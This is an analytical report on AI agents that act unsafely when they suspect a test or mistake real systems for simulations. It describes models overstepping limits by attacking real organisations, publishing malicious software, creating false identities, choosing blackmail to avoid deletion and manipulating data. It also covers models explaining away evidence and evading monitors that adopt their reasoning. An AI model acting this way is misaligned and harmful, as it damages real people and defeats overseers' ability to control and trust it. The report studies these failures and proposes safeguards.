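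Many of the unsafe actions seem to come from a drive to finish the job. When Alt added a safe way to do it, such as a clear stretch of worktop for the knife, the unsafe rate in the step-by-step formats fell from 40% to 25%. Alt proposes a separate monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records. Another proposal would require anyone who overrides the robot to name the hazard, to show that they know what they are permitting.

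Where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step ones. They acted unsafely in 29% of the episodes in which they suspected a test and 38% of the others. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the formats, because the models suspected a test most often in chat, where they were safer anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion had made no difference within any format, the mix of formats would still have produced rates of about 28% and 37%.

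A model that suspects it is being tested may also guess wrongly about what the examiner wants. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and mixed the chemicals.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic's security tests led to real harm when models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve secret text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and four models then acted against real organisations.

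| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was taking part in the exercise | Downloaded and changed user records until it lost access |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet, and later a real company | Broke into a company's system, then stopped |
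| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, then entered an outside system |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the first three incidents. At the time, Anthropic regarded them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because their instructions said they were offline. Even so, it thought Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever the model believed.

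Anthropic changed its explanation in September, after finding the fourth incident and running experiments on the first three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still treats the configuration error as the immediate cause, but also attributes the incidents to two faults in the models. These are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

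A model can cause this kind of harm without a configuration error. UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the model created false identities and submitted malicious code to the software site GitHub.

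### Evidence that changed the model's words but not its actions

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing separate copies of the model each output from the first incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only three outputs, about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not said whether the rest were real or simulated. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. But this difference cannot explain why the original described so many outputs as simulated.

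A well-calibrated agent should become more certain of the truth as evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should end up 91% sure that it is on the real internet. Mythos 5 did the opposite in the recorded run, which Anthropic paused at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility shortly after it committed to publishing the software, but almost none did by the time it published.

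Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points, changing the text the model saw to test how its behavior changed. When Anthropic added evidence of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, about as often as before.

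When the output included one unambiguous sentence stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model therefore seems to have had some reluctance to attack a target it accepted as real, but strong hints were not enough to convince it that the target was real.

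Reminders became less effective after a few turns. Anthropic replayed the model from a history in which it had already gone beyond its task, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity pushes it to continue. Because every replay started from such a history, the results may overstate how often the model would go beyond its task from a fresh start.

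The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring after the replays. Anthropic had cited that decision in July as a reason for cautious optimism. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, and in none when the company's name looked fictitious. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

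### Puzzles, simulations and safety tests

Research on Gemini suggests why an agent's belief that it is being tested can improve or worsen its behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the model in three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, it had to complete a clinic's patient records with some of the data missing. In another, it had to guess a number but could open the file containing the answer. In the third, it could avoid deletion only by blackmailing an employee. The team then used a language model to classify, from Gemini's reasoning, what kind of situation Gemini believed it was in.

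Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. These effects roughly cancelled out, so recognising that a scenario was artificial hardly changed the overall rate. In one case, Gemini called the scenario an ethics test, then manipulated the data anyway because it had found "an incredibly clever puzzle".

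The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused the behaviour. Scenarios that look like puzzles may also make cheating easier or the right course less clear. But if the beliefs do matter, an agent that takes a test for a puzzle may fail more often than it would in real use, so an examiner can't treat a suspicious agent's failure rate in tests as a lower limit on its rate in real use. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* gives earlier examples of both effects. The model QwQ-32B suspected a test and then refused to help with racist intimidation, whereas Claude Opus 4 noticed that a scenario was artificial and still chose blackmail. Nadeau suggests testing new models on real inputs that led older ones to misbehave, which avoids some of the problems of invented scenarios.

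Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the systems as real but assumed the people were bots or actors. Because everything in these runs was simulated, the results don't show how often the models would mistake a real system for a simulated one.

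Training may encourage models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where it is usually correct to conclude that a website or company is fake. Anthropic thinks this may bias them towards the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain. A model could then be well calibrated in training and still be wrong about most of the real systems it encounters later.

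### Whether to show an agent that a setting is real

Mythos 5 gave up its plan after reading a plain statement that the system was real. Adding such a notice to every real session may prevent harm, but the absence of the notice will then reveal every test, and tests are most informative when they look like real use.

Consider two hypothetical agents. The first does harm in 30% of the sessions it believes are simulated, the second does harm in 30% of the sessions it believes are real, and neither does harm in any other session. Without a notice, each agent takes half of all sessions to be simulated. With a notice, each always knows whether a session is simulated or real.

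| Agent | Notice in real sessions? | Harm in tests | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless in simulations | No | 15% | 15% |
| Careless in simulations | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Well behaved only in tests | No | 15% | 15% |
| Well behaved only in tests | Yes | 0% | 30% |

Without the notice, the tests correctly predict how much harm each agent does, but some of that harm is real. The notice protects people from the first agent, but it makes the second more dangerous and lets that agent pass every test. The designer would need to know which kind of agent they have, and tests that the agent can recognise are a poor way to find out.

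Examiners could put the same notice in their tests, but it would be false there, and agents might learn to distrust it. If one session in ten is real and examiners add the notice to half of their tests, an agent that reads it should conclude that there is only an 18% chance that the session is real. Leaving the notice out of tests preserves its value as a warning but makes the tests recognisable again.

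A clear statement of what the agent may touch avoids part of this dilemma, because it can be true in both tests and real sessions. If both state their limits in the same way, the agent can't use the statement to tell them apart. Such a statement would also have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which already knew that its target was real. When Anthropic replayed that incident with a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still engaged with the company's system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner refusing access cut this to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages or data. An explicit message from the operator cut it to zero.

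None of the original instructions specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks that doing so would probably have prevented the incidents. But stating the scope once at the start may not be enough, because the runs took 10 to 34 hours and a reminder lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within three turns. The designer may have to repeat the limits or enforce them with separate software.

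Developers can also give an agent the same way to give up on a task in tests and in real use. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task in every replay that started from the point where it lost its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

### Acting as if the consequences were real

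The dilemma would largely disappear if agents treated consequences as real whenever they were unsure whether they were being tested, because examiners could then hide the difference between tests and real use without making real sessions more dangerous. Anthropic similarly objects to the idea that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, because models may be unable to tell whether they are in one.

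The argument for the rule does not require the agent to be well calibrated. Suppose attacking a real company does 1,000 times as much harm as finishing an exercise does good. The attack is then justified only if the probability that the company is real is below about 0.1%. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this probability at one point in its run, the model answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Even 1% is about ten times the threshold.

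But a rule that applies only when an agent is uncertain gives it a reason to stop doubting. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The replays in which added evidence changed the model's words but not its actions also show that doubt alone does not lead to caution. The rule would have to apply even when the agent claims to be certain, and a developer would have to train the agent to follow it.

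Following the rule would also not prevent many failures. Opus 4.7 believed its target was real and attacked it because it assumed it had permission. In *SayDo*, the models voiced no suspicion of a test in 900 of the 1,015 unsafe episodes with visible reasoning. Unless they had unvoiced suspicions, they were already treating the scene as real when they did the dangerous thing.

A strict version of the rule would make some tests useless. In a security exercise, a model that treated every target as a real company that had not agreed to the attack would refuse to attack the practice network, and the examiners could not measure what it can do. The rule therefore has to let the model attack systems that the instructions clearly place in scope, while requiring it to treat everything else as real.

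Training can at least reduce the biased reasoning that lets an agent evade the rule. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained more on appropriate limits, including tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it could not finish. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), the version with extra training averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. The comparison used simulated scenarios, so it has the same weakness as the other replications.

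If an agent does not follow the rule, a monitor may still catch it, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can adopt its mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused, so without the reasoning it would have missed that incident. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate whenever either flags something.
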